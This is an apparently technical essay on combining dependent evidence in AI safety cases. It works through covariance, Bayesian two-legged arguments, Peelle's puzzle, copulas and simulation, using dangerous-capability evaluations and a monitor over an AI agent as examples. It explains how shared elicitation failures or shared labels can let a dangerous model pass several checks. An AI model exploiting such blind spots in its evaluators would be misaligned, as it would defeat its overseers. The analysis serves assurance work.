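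Assessors who have counts can calculate the covariance of two verdicts directly. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, compared several ways of checking 456 recorded runs of an AI customer-service agent for a telecoms company. The benchmark's own scoring failed 231 runs, and a warning monitor flagged 183. They agreed on 161 failures, compared with 93 expected if their verdicts were independent. The correlation is 0.61, and the highest possible for those totals is 0.81. Agreement alone wouldn't show shared error, but the monitor had learned from the scoring's labels, and Huang concludes that sources which share labels count as one source of evidence. A separate check of the agent's actions against written rules overlapped with the scoring on 178 runs, compared with 171 expected by chance, and the correlation was only 0.07.

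*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) requires, in general terms, that an AI assurance case state which assumptions are shared and not pool evidence without considering dependence. These formulas are enough to act on that requirement for two legs if the evidence doesn't change what the assessor believes about the assumptions, though it often does.

### A specification and a test oracle that can both be wrong

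Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a fuller model of one two-legged argument. In the first leg, engineers run the software on 4,602 demands, and the test oracle reports no failures. In the second, they verify mathematically that the software matches its specification. The model is a Bayesian network with six variables:

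- the software's true probability of failure on demand
- whether the specification is correct
- whether the oracle is correct
- the result of the tests
- the result of the verification
- whether the assessor accepts the claim, which is that the software fails on fewer than one in 1,000 demands

The specification influences the oracle, the quality of the software and the verification. Littlewood and Wright also assume, pessimistically, that any software passes verification against a wrong specification and that a wrong oracle never reports a failure. These assumptions have the same effect as a total failure of elicitation, which lets even a dangerous model pass.

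The figure of 4,602 comes from one of their earlier calculations, in which that many tests gave 99% confidence. The calculation assumed that the oracle was perfect and that every failure probability from 0 to 1 was equally likely before testing. (*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that a more cautious starting belief changes the number of tests required, even when none of them fails.) If the oracle can be wrong, the same tests give much less confidence.

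In the main example, the specification and the oracle each have an 80% chance of being correct, and the covariance between the two is 0.06. This gives a 70% chance that both are correct, a 10% chance that both are wrong, a 10% chance that only the specification is wrong, and a 10% chance that only the oracle is wrong. Verification alone leaves a doubt of 12%, testing alone leaves 7.4%, and together they leave 6.2%. An assessor who multiplied the separate doubts from verification and testing would report about 0.9%, which is too low by a factor of almost seven.

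Only part of that factor comes from the link between the specification and the oracle. Making the two independent in Littlewood and Wright's formula gives a doubt of 3.2% from both legs, so the link roughly doubles the doubt. The rest comes from counting prior confidence twice, since the model already gives the claim a probability of 79% before any evidence. Comparing a product of doubts with a full model can therefore make dependence look worse than it is.

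The next table shows the results of the same formula for other covariances, with the specification and the oracle kept at 80% each. The doubts in the second row are from Littlewood and Wright, and the others are calculated from their formula. Verification alone leaves 12% doubt in every row.

| Covariance | Correlation | Doubt from testing alone | Doubt from both legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.6% | 3.2% |
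| 0.06 | 0.38 | 7.4% | 6.2% |
| 0.10 | 0.63 | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 0.16 | 1 | 8.8% | 10.4% |

The doubt is no longer exactly linear in the covariance, because passing the tests changes how likely the specification and the oracle are to be right. It is now a ratio of two linear expressions in the covariance. The curve is still nearly straight, since a line from the first row to the last would give 5.9% at a covariance of 0.06, close to the true 6.2%. Bloomfield and Littlewood's bound can still hold exactly if the assessor first updates p and the covariance using the evidence.

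Littlewood and Wright give another example in which dependence seems to matter far more. Verification against a correct specification is now infallible, and the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the oracle is certain to be right whenever the specification is wrong, the doubt from both legs is 0.00022. If the oracle is instead certain to be wrong whenever the specification is, and nothing else changes, the doubt is 0.098, more than 400 times as much.

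That range is real, but its ends are the two extreme cases. With the oracle's overall chance of being correct held at 80%, the low figure requires a correlation of −0.25 and the high figure a correlation of 1. Independence gives a doubt of 2.4%, so an assessor who wrongly assumed independence would understate the doubt by a factor of at most four. Most of the 400-fold difference comes from negative dependence, where the tests are reliable exactly when the verification is not.

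### The sign of one covariance

Littlewood and Wright's abstract mentions "a reasonably plausible example" in which a second leg reduces the doubt to a third. In that example each leg alone leaves a doubt of 0.12, and both together leave 0.045. Their January 2007 preprint describes the covariance between the specification and the oracle as 0.075, slightly higher than before. The probabilities it prints imply the opposite sign:

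| | Oracle correct | Oracle wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Specification correct | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Specification wrong | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The specification is correct with a probability of 0.65 and the oracle with a probability of 0.50. If they were independent, both would be correct with a probability of 0.325. The table gives this joint probability as 0.25, so the covariance is 0.25 − 0.325 = −0.075. The printed probabilities reproduce all three reported doubts, so the results are based on negative dependence.

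With everything else the same, the doubt remaining after both legs would be 0.07 with independence and about 0.09 with a covariance of +0.075. At +0.075, the second leg would remove about a quarter of the doubt instead of almost two-thirds. In the printed table, the oracle is right 71% of the time when the specification is wrong but only 38% of the time when the specification is right. Littlewood and Wright expect the reverse in their introduction, since engineers who get the specification wrong will probably carry the mistake into the oracle. The example shows what an unusually complementary pair of legs could achieve, and it would be a poor guide to what an ordinary second leg adds.

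### How good news can lower confidence

In the last row of the table of covariances, the two legs together leave more doubt than testing alone, although each leg supports the claim on its own. Multiplying doubts could not give that result. It happens because passing a test is evidence about the test as well as the system.

A version of the running example, with invented numbers, shows how. It has 1,000 models, half below the danger threshold and half above it. Elicitation fails for 10 models in each half, and those 20 pass any test. When elicitation works, the task suite passes every safe model and fails every dangerous one. The human trial also fails every dangerous model in these cases, but it passes only one safe model in five, because even slight help from the model counts as a failure.

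The suite passes 510 models, of which 10 are dangerous, so a pass leaves a doubt of 2%. The trial passes 118 models, made up of 98 well-elicited safe models and the 20 poorly elicited ones. Ten of the 118 are dangerous, so a pass leaves a doubt of 8.5%. Either pass alone lowers the assessor's doubt from the initial 50%. But all 118 models that pass the trial also pass the suite, so an assessor who has seen a pass in the suite and then sees one in the trial should raise their doubt from 2% to 8.5%. This happens because every poorly elicited model passes the trial, while few well-elicited safe models do. The second pass therefore raises the chance that elicitation failed from 4% to 17%, which makes the first pass weaker evidence of safety.

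Littlewood and Wright found a more extreme case by searching numerically for suitable inputs. Confidence starts at 80%. Verification alone raises it to 96.6%, and 10,006 tests without a failure alone raise it to 99.96%. With both, it is 96.7%, so adding verification to testing multiplies the remaining doubt by almost 90. They emphasise that successful testing slightly increases the doubt about the specification and so weakens the verification leg. Their figures suggest that verification causes most of the loss of confidence. In this example, the software is hardly ever perfect, so it has less than a 1% chance of passing verification against a correct specification, but it is certain to pass against a wrong one. When it passes, the probability that the specification is wrong rises from 0.04% to 3.7%. A wrong specification usually means the test oracle is wrong too, in which case the 10,006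 tests provide no evidence.

Good test results can lower confidence in the same way when the argument has only a single leg. In another of their examples, 17,921 tests without a failure lower confidence from 99.6% to 66.8%, because the probability that the oracle is wrong rises from under 1% to 47%. The assessor comes to think that a faulty oracle explains the perfect record better than excellent software does. Similarly, if a frontier model failed every task in a suite, including some that its predecessor had managed, an assessor would suspect that the elicitation was faulty.

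*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds a related effect when the assessor doubts that test outcomes are independent. A long run of successes can eventually reduce confidence, unless the software might be completely free of faults. In Littlewood and Wright's examples, confidence falls even though the software might be perfect, because their oracle may be unable to detect failures at all. If the claim is that the software is perfect, rather than that it seldom fails, their model does guarantee that testing without failures never lowers confidence, because perfect software always passes the tests.

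Littlewood and Wright admit that some of the inputs in these searches are unlikely to match any real expert's beliefs, and they leave open whether the reversal happens in practice. Their pessimistic assumptions about wrong specifications and oracles make the reversal more likely. But the table of covariances uses their ordinary inputs, and the reversal still begins at a correlation a little above 0.63. If one team prepares a model for both tests, the elicitation failures might well be that strongly correlated. Before counting a second pass in favour of a claim, an assessor should ask how often a safe, fully elicited model would pass that test, and how often a poorly elicited one would.

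## Where the linear rule gives the wrong answer

A covariance completely describes the dependence between two true-or-false assumptions, and covariances do so for any number of legs whose errors are normal and add together. Many safety cases fit neither description. For them, the variance of a weighted sum is still right, but the probability it implies depends on the shape of the distribution. JCGM's GUM warns that a level of confidence near 100% is "rather uncertain", partly because so little is known about the far ends of the distribution, where safety cases make many of their claims.

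Five kinds of failure seem most likely to mislead an assessor. (Except where a source is named, the inputs to the examples are invented and the calculations are illustrations.)

### An assumption that fails completely or not at all

Suppose elicitation has a 5% chance of missing 3 units of the model's ability and otherwise misses nothing. As before, the task suite and the human trial each put the model 2 units below the threshold, and each has a private error with variance 0.5.

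Covariance propagation uses only the average and the variance of the elicitation error. The average shortfall is 0.05 × 3, or 0.15 units, which moves the estimate to 1.85 units below the threshold. The variance of the shortfall is 0.05 × 0.95 × 3², or 0.43. Averaging the two legs halves the private variance to 0.25, so the total variance is 0.68 and the standard deviation is 0.82. That gives a z of 2.25 and a doubt of 1.2%.

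The exact answer takes two lines. If elicitation worked, the model's ability is 2 units below the threshold with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the chance that it is really above the threshold is about 0.003%. If elicitation failed, the best estimate is 1 unit above the threshold, and the chance is 97.7%. With a flat prior:

doubt = 0.95 × 0.003% + 0.05 × 97.7% = 4.9%

The covariance calculation therefore understates the doubt by a factor of four. An assessor who used the same variances but treated the legs as independent would report 0.33%, and the covariance calculation closes only about a fifth of the gap between that figure and the correct one.

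Adding legs makes the discrepancy worse:

| Legs averaged | Doubt from the covariance rule | Exact doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| 4 | 0.64% | 4.99% |
| 10 | 0.37% | 5.0% |

The exact doubt rises slightly as legs are added. More legs reduce the private error, so the assessor can be more confident that a properly elicited model would be safe and a poorly elicited one would be dangerous, but the added legs provide no evidence about which of the two the assessor has.

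The covariance rule can also overstate doubt. If failed elicitation missed 10 units instead of 3, the variance of the shortfall would be 4.75 and the rule would give a doubt of 25%. The exact doubt would still be 5%, because once a miss is large enough to make the claim false, a larger miss doesn't make the claim more likely to be false. The rule's doubt rises anyway because the variance grows with the square of the miss.

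JCGM warns in a supplement to the GUM that the usual method may be invalid when one input has a non-normal distribution and contributes most of the uncertainty. The sum of many small independent errors is close to normal, but when one large shared error dominates, the total has roughly the same distribution as that error. In the example, elicitation accounts for 63% of the variance with two legs and 90% with ten. A quicker check is to multiply the probability that the assumption fails by the probability that the claim would then be false. If the calculated doubt is lower than this product, as 1.2% is lower than 4.9%, the calculation is wrong.

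### Passes that stop adding evidence

A similar limit applies when the legs give only pass-or-fail verdicts. Suppose elicitation has a 5% chance of failing, and that both legs pass any model when it fails. When elicitation works, each leg always passes a safe model and passes a dangerous one 1 time in 20.

A dangerous model passes one leg with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.75%, so a single pass has a likelihood ratio of about 10:1. It passes both legs with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05² = 5.24%, so the exact ratio for two passes is 19:1. Multiplying the two single-pass ratios gives 105:1. The correction for normally distributed scores divides the sum of the log likelihood ratios by 1 + (n − 1)r. The legs' verdicts on dangerous models have a correlation of 0.49, so the corrected ratio is 23:1, which is much closer to the exact ratio.

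An assessor might be encouraged by that, but the correction gets worse as legs are added:

| Legs passed | Exact ratio | Corrected for correlation | Multiplied as if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19:1 | 23:1 | 105:1 |
| 3 | 20:1 | 34:1 | 1,080:1 |
| 5 | 20:1 | 52:1 | 113,000:1 |
| 10 | 20:1 | 75:1 | 13 billion:1 |

From even prior odds, ten passes leave a doubt of 4.8%, but the corrected ratio gives 1.3%. With more legs, the corrected ratio would level off at about 119:1, which is almost six times too high.

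The correction assumes that the shared error can take any size, so a long run of passes would require an unusually large error. In this example, the failed assumption produces a perfect run every time. The correction also assumes that the legs have the same correlation whether the claim is true or false, but here their verdicts on safe models never vary. At least for two legs, the mistake doesn't come from the covariance itself, because an assessor who used it to calculate the chance that a dangerous model passes both would get the exact answer, 5.24%.

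However many legs a model passes, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the probability that the assumption fails, which here is 1/0.05, or 20. If failed elicitation let a dangerous model pass every leg only half the time, the limit would be 40. An assessor can calculate this limit before combining any evidence and should reject a result above it. A leg that doesn't depend on elicitation can raise the ratio past the limit. If safe models always pass such a leg and dangerous ones pass it 1 time in 20, adding it to the first two legs raises the ratio from 19:1 to about 380:1. A third leg of the original kind raises it only to 20:1.

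### Three legs that look independent in pairs

When a case has three true-or-false assumptions, covariances are no longer enough to determine how often all three fail together. Suppose each assumption has a 10% chance of failing and every pair is uncorrelated, so that any two fail together 1% of the time. If the three were fully independent, all of them would fail together 0.1% of the time, but zero covariances are consistent with any figure from 0 to 1%.

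To see how the upper figure could arise, imagine 100 evaluations that each use three legs: a task suite, a human trial and a review by outside experts. In one evaluation, a contractor who worked on all three legs makes a mistake that causes all three assumptions to fail. Exactly one assumption fails in 27 others, nine for each leg, and none fails in the remaining 72. Each assumption then fails 10 times in 100, and each pair fails together once in 100, as they would if the assumptions were independent. An assessor who checked every pair against these records would find no correlation, multiply the three probabilities and report a doubt of 0.1%. If each leg is worthless when its assumption fails, the doubt could be 1%.

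The lower figure is equally consistent with the covariances. If each pair of assumptions failed together 1% of the time but all three never did, at least one leg would always be sound.

Counting the unknowns shows why this happens. A full description of n true-or-false assumptions needs 2ⁿ − 1 probabilities. The failure probabilities and the covariances supply only n(n + 1)/2 numbers:

| Assumptions | Probabilities needed | Numbers supplied |
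|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 |
| 5 | 31 | 15 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 55 |

Normal errors avoid the problem because averages and covariances fully determine a joint normal distribution. JCGM assigns that distribution when the estimates and their covariances are the only information available. This convention is reasonable for a laboratory, but it sets the probability of joint failure without any evidence about it.

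Positive correlation widens the range. If every pair of assumptions has a correlation of 0.44, so that any two fail together 5% of the time, all three could fail together anywhere from 0 to 5% of the time. Where the probability falls in that range depends on what causes the correlation. If the cause is a single event that defeats all three assumptions, and their other failures are independent, the probability that all three fail is 4.7%. An assessor who suspects such a cause should give the third leg almost no credit, because adding it only lowers the probability of joint failure from 5% to 4.7%.

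The linear rule may give the wrong answer when a safety case has three or more legs and nobody has stated the probability that all of them fail at once. Pairwise correlations alone don't determine that probability, so an assessor who calculates it from them has made a further assumption.

### A shared error that multiplies

In the running example, a shared elicitation error lowers both scores by the same number of units. Many shared errors instead change every result by the same percentage. For example, a developer might convert test scores into the length of task that a model can complete, and the conversion might be 20% too high or too low for every test.

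Percentage errors can make the covariance rule return a strange answer, a problem nuclear physicists call Peelle's pertinent puzzle. R. W. Peelle described it in an informal memorandum at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in 1987. *Probabilistic interpretation of Peelle’s pertinent puzzle and its resolution* (Hanson, Kawano and Talou, 2004) reproduces the memorandum. Two experiments measure the same quantity and get 1.5 and 1.0. Each result has an independent error of 10%, and the two share an error of 20%. The standard weighted average is 0.88, which is below both measurements, with a standard uncertainty of 0.22.

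The running example gave its legs equal weight because their variances were equal. When variances differ, the usual choice is the pair of weights that adds up to 1 and gives the average the smallest variance. For results with variances v₁ and v₂ and covariance *c*, the weight on the first is:

w₁ = (v₂ − *c*) / (v₁ + v₂ − 2*c*)

In the puzzle, the first variance is 1.5² × (0.1² + 0.2²), or 0.1125. The second is 1.0² × (0.1² + 0.2²), or 0.05, and the covariance is 1.5 × 1.0 × 0.2², or 0.06. Because the covariance is larger than the second variance, the weight on 1.5 is negative, at −0.24. The weights sum to 1, so the weight on 1.0 is 1.24, and the weighted average is 0.88.

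A negative weight can be right. Hanson and colleagues describe an experiment in which background radiation grows steadily and has to be subtracted from each reading. If the background is 1.5 times as large during the first measurement, an error in estimating it affects the first result 1.5 times as much as the second. The first result came out higher, which suggests that the experimenters subtracted too little background. If so, both results are too high, and 0.88 is a sensible answer.

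This answer is wrong if the shared error is a common scale factor. Multiplying two equal quantities by the same factor leaves them equal, so the gap between 1.5 and 1.0 contains no information about the factor. *On the use of the covariance matrix to fit correlated data* (D'Agostini, 1994) traces the mistake to the linear approximation behind the covariance matrix. Using that matrix is equivalent to fitting a scale factor, with a penalty for moving away from 1, while keeping the private errors at their original size. In Peelle's puzzle the best-fit factor is 0.76. This shrinks the measurements to 1.15 and 0.76 and the gap between them from 0.5 to 0.38, but the private errors stay at 0.15 and 0.10, so the two results appear to agree better than they do. If the private errors shrink along with the measurements, the apparent improvement disappears and the answer is the ordinary weighted average,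 1.15.

The effect also occurs with smaller errors than Peelle's. In D'Agostini's example, results of 8.0 and 8.5, with independent errors of 2% and a shared scale error of 10%, combine to 7.87, which is below both. The bias grows as measurements are added, and with a 10% scale error it exceeds the scale error once there are more than 11 measurements. D'Agostini had encountered the problem in an analysis of particle collisions, where including higher data points lowered the fitted curve. A shared offset of the same size increases the uncertainty but doesn't change the best estimate.

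Physicists still disagreed about the cause almost twenty years later. In *Peelle's Pertinent Puzzle*, Neudecker, Frühwirth and Leeb (2012) argue that nonlinearity is not the only cause, and they blame improperly estimated covariance matrices. They find that the standard method gives the exact average and variance when the matrix is correct. *Peelle’s Pertinent Puzzle and its Solution*, a conference paper of the same year, adds that the effect occurs for products but not for sums. The two diagnoses are closely related. If both experiments measure one quantity, a 20% scale error should be 20% of the same true value in each. Peelle's matrix uses 20% of 1.5 for one and 20% of 1.0 for the other, so it evaluates the sensitivity to the scale factor at two different points, which can be described as either a bad linear approximation or a bad covariance matrix.

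For a safety case, the danger is a combined estimate that is too low. Suppose two tests measure the longest task a model can complete as 1.5 and 1.0 hours, with Peelle's percentage errors, and the danger threshold is 0.95 hours. The covariance rule gives 62% confidence that the model is below the threshold, although both test results were above it.

Taking logarithms avoids the bias because it turns multiplication into addition, and JCGM points out that the linear form is then exact. On a logarithmic scale, the two results have equal private errors and a shared offset, so the combined estimate is the plain average of their logarithms. This corresponds to 1.22 hours, and confidence that the model is below the threshold falls to 12%. D'Agostini prefers to combine the results with the overall scale error left out of the matrix, then report that error separately.

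The obvious sign of trouble is an estimate outside the range of the measurements. Another is a negative weight, which appears when the correlation exceeds the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger. In Peelle's case the correlation is 0.8 and the ratio is 0.67, so one weight is negative. With many legs, the bias can be serious even when the estimate stays within the range, so the calculation is worth repeating in logarithms whenever a shared error is a percentage.

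### The same correlation with different extremes

Two pairs of errors can have the same correlation and still differ in how often they are extreme together. A copula describes how quantities depend on each other, separately from how each one behaves alone. Jointly normal errors have a normal copula. The Student t copula comes from the t distribution, which is also bell-shaped but makes very large errors more likely.

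Demarta and McNeil's *The t Copula and Related Copulas* builds on the fact that the joint t distribution is a mixture of normal ones. One way to generate a pair of t-distributed errors is to draw two correlated normal errors and multiply both by the same random factor. The factor is occasionally large, and when it is, both errors tend to be large. An assessor faces a similar situation when they don't know how reliable a whole field of testing is. If the tests are generally less accurate than their stated errors suggest, large errors will tend to occur together.

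The next table compares the two copulas at a correlation of 0.5. The t copula has four degrees of freedom. (Fewer degrees of freedom mean more extreme errors, and four is the number that JCGM would assign to the average of five repeated readings.)

| Probability that each leg fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, normal copula | Both fail, t copula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
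| 1% | 0.01% | 0.13% | 0.29% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.0054% | 0.026% |

The choice of copula makes little difference when each leg fails 5% of the time, but it changes the joint probability almost fivefold when each fails 0.1% of the time. If one such leg fails, the chance that the other also fails is about 5% under the normal copula and 26% under the t copula. Even with zero correlation, two legs that each fail 1% of the time would fail together 0.095% of the time under this t copula, more than nine times as often as independent legs.

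In the running example, each leg has a variance of 1 and the correlation is 0.5. For a strong claim, where both legs put the model 4 units below the threshold, the doubt is 1 in 520,000 if the errors are normal and 1 in 2,600 if they follow the joint t distribution with the same variances and correlation. When both legs put the model 2 units below, the doubt is 1.05% with normal errors and slightly less, 0.7%, with the t distribution. Ordinary results would therefore do little to show an assessor which distribution is right.

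The GUM uses the t distribution when an uncertainty comes from only a few readings, but JCGM notes that the GUM doesn't cover such inputs when they are also dependent.

An assessor should be suspicious when the claimed doubt depends on a z well above 3, or when the standard deviations are rough judgements. If learning that the task suite was wrong by five times its stated error would also make the assessor distrust the human trial's stated error, the two legs are linked in a way that their correlation doesn't capture.

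### Adding terms for curvature

The GUM has its own remedy for relationships that aren't straight lines. If the inputs are independent and normally distributed, JCGM adds these terms to the variance:

Σ Σ [½ (∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ)² + (∂f/∂xᵢ)(∂³f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ²)] u²(xᵢ) u²(xⱼ)

Here f is the formula for the result, and the sums run over all the inputs. The second and third derivatives measure how the sensitivities vary with the inputs.

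These terms matter most when the sensitivity at the best estimate is zero. Suppose a developer's prompts differ from the best possible ones by an amount m, in either direction, and the resulting shortfall in measured ability is m². The best estimate of m is 0, with a standard uncertainty of 1. The slope of m² is zero at that point, so the linear rule gives zero uncertainty from prompting. The second derivative is 2, so the extra term is ½ × 2² × 1 × 1 = 2. This is exactly the variance of m² when m is normal.

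Even with the correct variance, the doubt can still be wrong. If two legs put the model 2 units below the threshold, the estimate should be corrected to 1 unit below, because the average shortfall is 1 unit. With the same private errors as before, the total variance is 2.25, and a normal curve gives a doubt of 25%. The exact figure is about 17%, because the distribution of m² is skewed.

The extra terms help very little with the five failures. In the all-or-nothing example, the shortfall adds to the estimate, so every second and third derivative is zero and the doubt stays at 1.2%. In Peelle's puzzle, the terms enlarge the two variances slightly and move the answer from 0.88 to 0.89. The terms also assume independent normal inputs, so they can't describe joint failures. JCGM recommends simulation for problems that violate these conditions.

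### Simulating the whole distribution

Monte Carlo propagation uses each input's full distribution instead of just its average and variance. The assessor draws a random value for every input, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. JCGM uses the average of the results as the estimate and their standard deviation as its standard uncertainty. The assessor can then take the share of results below a threshold as the probability that the true value is below it, without assuming a normal curve.

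In the elicitation example, each trial would go as follows:

1. Draw the elicitation shortfall, which is 3 units with a probability of 5% and otherwise zero.
2. Draw a private error for each leg from a normal distribution with a variance of 0.5.
3. Start at 2 units below the threshold, add the shortfall, and subtract the average of the private errors.
4. Record whether the resulting ability is above the threshold.

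In a million trials, about 48,900 would end above the threshold, so the estimate would be within a few hundredths of a percentage point of the exact doubt, 4.9%. Van der Veen and colleagues introduce the method with simple worked examples, such as the molar mass of phenol.

Estimating small doubts takes many trials. For an interval that contains the true value with probability p, JCGM advises using at least 10,000/(1 − p) trials, which is 200,000 for 95% and 100 million for 99.99%. Ordinary computers can run that many for a simple formula. When each trial is slow, JCGM suggests running only 50 or 100, taking their average and standard deviation, and assuming a normal distribution. In a safety case, that would bring back the original problem. If elicitation fails 5% of the time, 50 trials have an 8% chance of including no failures, and even if they include some, the normal distribution misrepresents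 them.

Simulation is also a good way to check covariance propagation, the GUM's usual method. JCGM provides a procedure for comparing the two and still prefers covariance propagation where it has been shown to work. An assessor who gets 1.2% from covariance propagation and 4.9% from simulation knows that covariance propagation doesn't work here.

But a simulation's result depends on the distributions it draws from. An assessor who described the elicitation shortfall as a normal error with an average of 0.15 and a variance of 0.43 would get 1.2% again, however many trials they ran. An assessor who supplies only covariances has the same problem, because JCGM turns them into a joint normal distribution, and anyone who wants a different joint distribution has to supply it. For three true-or-false assumptions, the assessor has to specify the probability that all three fail together before running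 the simulation.

### Splitting the case by what might be true

An explicit mixture is often simpler than a simulation and makes the important assumption easier to see. The assessor lists the possible states of the shared assumption, calculates the doubt in each, and weights the results by the probability of each state:

doubt = Σ P(state, given the evidence) × P(claim is false, given the state and the evidence)

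The exact answer of 4.9% was a mixture of two states, and almost all of that doubt comes from the 5% chance of failed elicitation. Reducing that chance to 1% would cut the doubt to 1.0%, which no number of extra legs could achieve.

Partial failures of elicitation are probably more realistic than a strict choice between success and failure, and a few states are enough to represent them. Suppose elicitation has a 90% chance of being complete, an 8% chance of missing 1 unit, and a 2% chance of missing 3 units. The doubts in these three states are 0.003%, 2.3% and 97.7%, and their weighted total is 2.1%.

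Covariance propagation is still useful within each state. Even when elicitation worked, two legs may share a small, roughly normal scoring error. The assessor can include the covariance from this error in each state's calculation and handle the large, lopsided elicitation error separately.

The weights should reflect the evidence as well as the assessor's initial beliefs. With a flat prior, the test results don't change the 5% chance that elicitation failed. Suppose instead that the assessor's best guess before testing was 1 unit above the threshold, with a variance of 4, as in an earlier version of the example. Two results at 2 units below the threshold are more likely if elicitation failed than if it worked, so they raise the probability of failure from 5% to 13%. The doubt is also about 13%. With the same prior, the covariance rule gives a doubt of 3%. It can't make this adjustment because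 in a linear-Gaussian model the results can shift the estimate of the shared error but can't change how uncertain that estimate is.

The same approach works when the assessor is unsure how an error enters the calculation. Hanson and colleagues recommend averaging over the possible models if nobody knows whether the shared error in Peelle's puzzle adds or multiplies. Weighting one model of each kind equally, they get an estimate of 1.04 with a standard uncertainty of 0.30. This uncertainty is larger than under either model alone because it includes the difference between their estimates. When the claim involves a threshold, it is safer to average the probabilities. In the example with a threshold of 0.95 hours, the additive model gives 62% confidence and the logarithmic one 12%, so equal weights give 37%. Hanson and colleagues would prefer that the experimenters report enough detail to settle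 which model applies.

Mixtures become unwieldy with many assumptions, since ten true-or-false assumptions have 1,024 possible states. An assessor can usually consider only the few states in which a single failure defeats several legs. Each of those states still needs a probability, and a safety case seldom has enough data to estimate one.

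## Estimating how strongly two arguments depend on each other

All the methods so far need a number for the dependence between legs, whether a correlation, a covariance or the probability that both fail. An assessor can look for this number in the safety case itself, in records of past failures or in experiments on AI models. Few of these sources provide a number that fits two legs of a real case, though some are better than a guess.

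### Listing what the legs share

The cheapest method is an overlap inventory. The assessor lists each leg's assumptions, data, tools, graders and people, then marks whatever appears in both lists. For the task suite and the human trial, the result might look like this. (The entries, and the numbers that follow, are invented.)

| | Task suite | Human trial | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Full elicitation; correct conversion of scores to the danger threshold | The same two, and participants who resemble real users | Elicitation, conversion |
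| Data | 400 written tasks | Six practical exercises | None |
| Tools | The developer's scaffolding | The developer's scaffolding | Scaffolding |
| Graders | An AI model | Human specialists | None |
| People | The developer's evaluation team | The same team, with outside participants | Evaluation team |

Some of these overlaps create the same danger. Shared scaffolding and a shared team matter mainly because they could spoil elicitation in both legs, so the assessor should count that danger once.

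The assessor then estimates how much of each leg's doubt comes from the shared items. Suppose the doubt is 5% for the suite and 10% for the trial. As in an earlier example, failed elicitation accounts for 2 percentage points of each. Faulty conversion of the scores accounts for another 0.5 points of each, and the rest is specific to each leg. If these causes are independent of one another, the probability that both legs fail is about 2.7%, compared with 0.5% if the legs had nothing in common. The assessor can then calculate the correlation, 0.33, from these figures instead of guessing it.

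One way to check the inventory is to ask the experts, "If the suite missed a dangerous ability, how likely is it that the trial missed it too?" The inventory implies an answer of 54%, which is 2.7% divided by 5%. It implies 27% for the reverse question, how likely the suite is to have missed an ability that the trial missed. An expert who answers 10% or 90% to the first question either disagrees with the inventory or knows of something missing from it.

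Two-legged arguments vary widely in how much their legs share. Bloomfield and Littlewood describe some that combine a mathematical proof with statistical testing, and others in which two teams of analysts assess exactly the same evidence without communicating. An inventory of what the legs share in the second kind would include almost everything except the analysts.

An inventory includes only the overlaps that somebody notices, so it will tend to understate dependence. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite an example from physics, Henrion and Fischhoff's (1986) work on more than a century of measurements of physical constants, including the speed of light and the charge on the electron. Physicists around the world checked each other's work but still overstated the accuracy of their results. This suggests that separate institutions and a tradition of mutual criticism are weak grounds for assuming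 independence, though it doesn't provide a correlation to use in a safety case.

### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Two teams can share nothing on the list and still fail on the same problems, because some problems are hard for everyone. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, modeled this for N-version programming, in which several teams write programs to the same specification and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs.

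For each possible input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on it. If a manager picks two programmers independently, both of their programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that the system will meet gives:

P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If the two failures were independent, the probability of both would equal the squared average. The variance in difficulty between inputs is the covariance of the two failures. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if practically every input is equally difficult. So even though the programmers work independently in this model, their programs' failures are correlated whenever difficulty varies.

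Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 99% of inputs each cause one program in 1,000 to fail and the other 1% each cause one in ten to fail. The average failure rate is about 0.2%, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together on about 4 inputs in a million. They actually fail together on 101 in a million, about 25 times as many. The correlation between the failures is only 0.05, which an assessor might easily dismiss. Three programs would fail together nearly 1,300 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture such behaviour.

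In a safety case, the models under test correspond to the inputs, and the evaluators to the programmers. Some models' abilities may be hard to elicit no matter who designs the test. The all-or-nothing elicitation failure in earlier examples is an extreme case where θ is 1 for a few models because every test misses what they can do.

Eckhardt and Lee's model draws both programs from one population of programmers. In a 1989 paper that Bloomfield and Littlewood cite, Littlewood and Miller extended the idea to deliberately different development methods, A and B, each with its own pattern of difficulty:

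P(both fail) = (average of θ for A) × (average of θ for B) + covariance of the two θs

The covariance can now be negative. If the 1% of inputs that are hard for method A are easy for method B, and vice versa, the two programs in the example fail together on 3 inputs in a million instead of 101. That is slightly fewer than if they failed independently, but as with the true-or-false assumptions earlier, nearly all the benefit comes from removing the positive covariance.

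Bloomfield and Littlewood say that engineers would treat a claim of negative covariance between two programs "with justifiable suspicion". They think such a claim may be easier to justify for two arguments, because people might understand the weaknesses of arguments better. But they expect that assumptions chosen to avoid each other's weaknesses would have to be more modest, so each argument would need more evidence to reach the same confidence.

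Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students wrote 27 programs to one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. The instructors told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

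Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random tests. On each test, they compared each program's 241 results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. All 27 of the students' programs succeeded on more than 99% of the tests, 23 of them succeeded on more than 99.9%, and six never failed.

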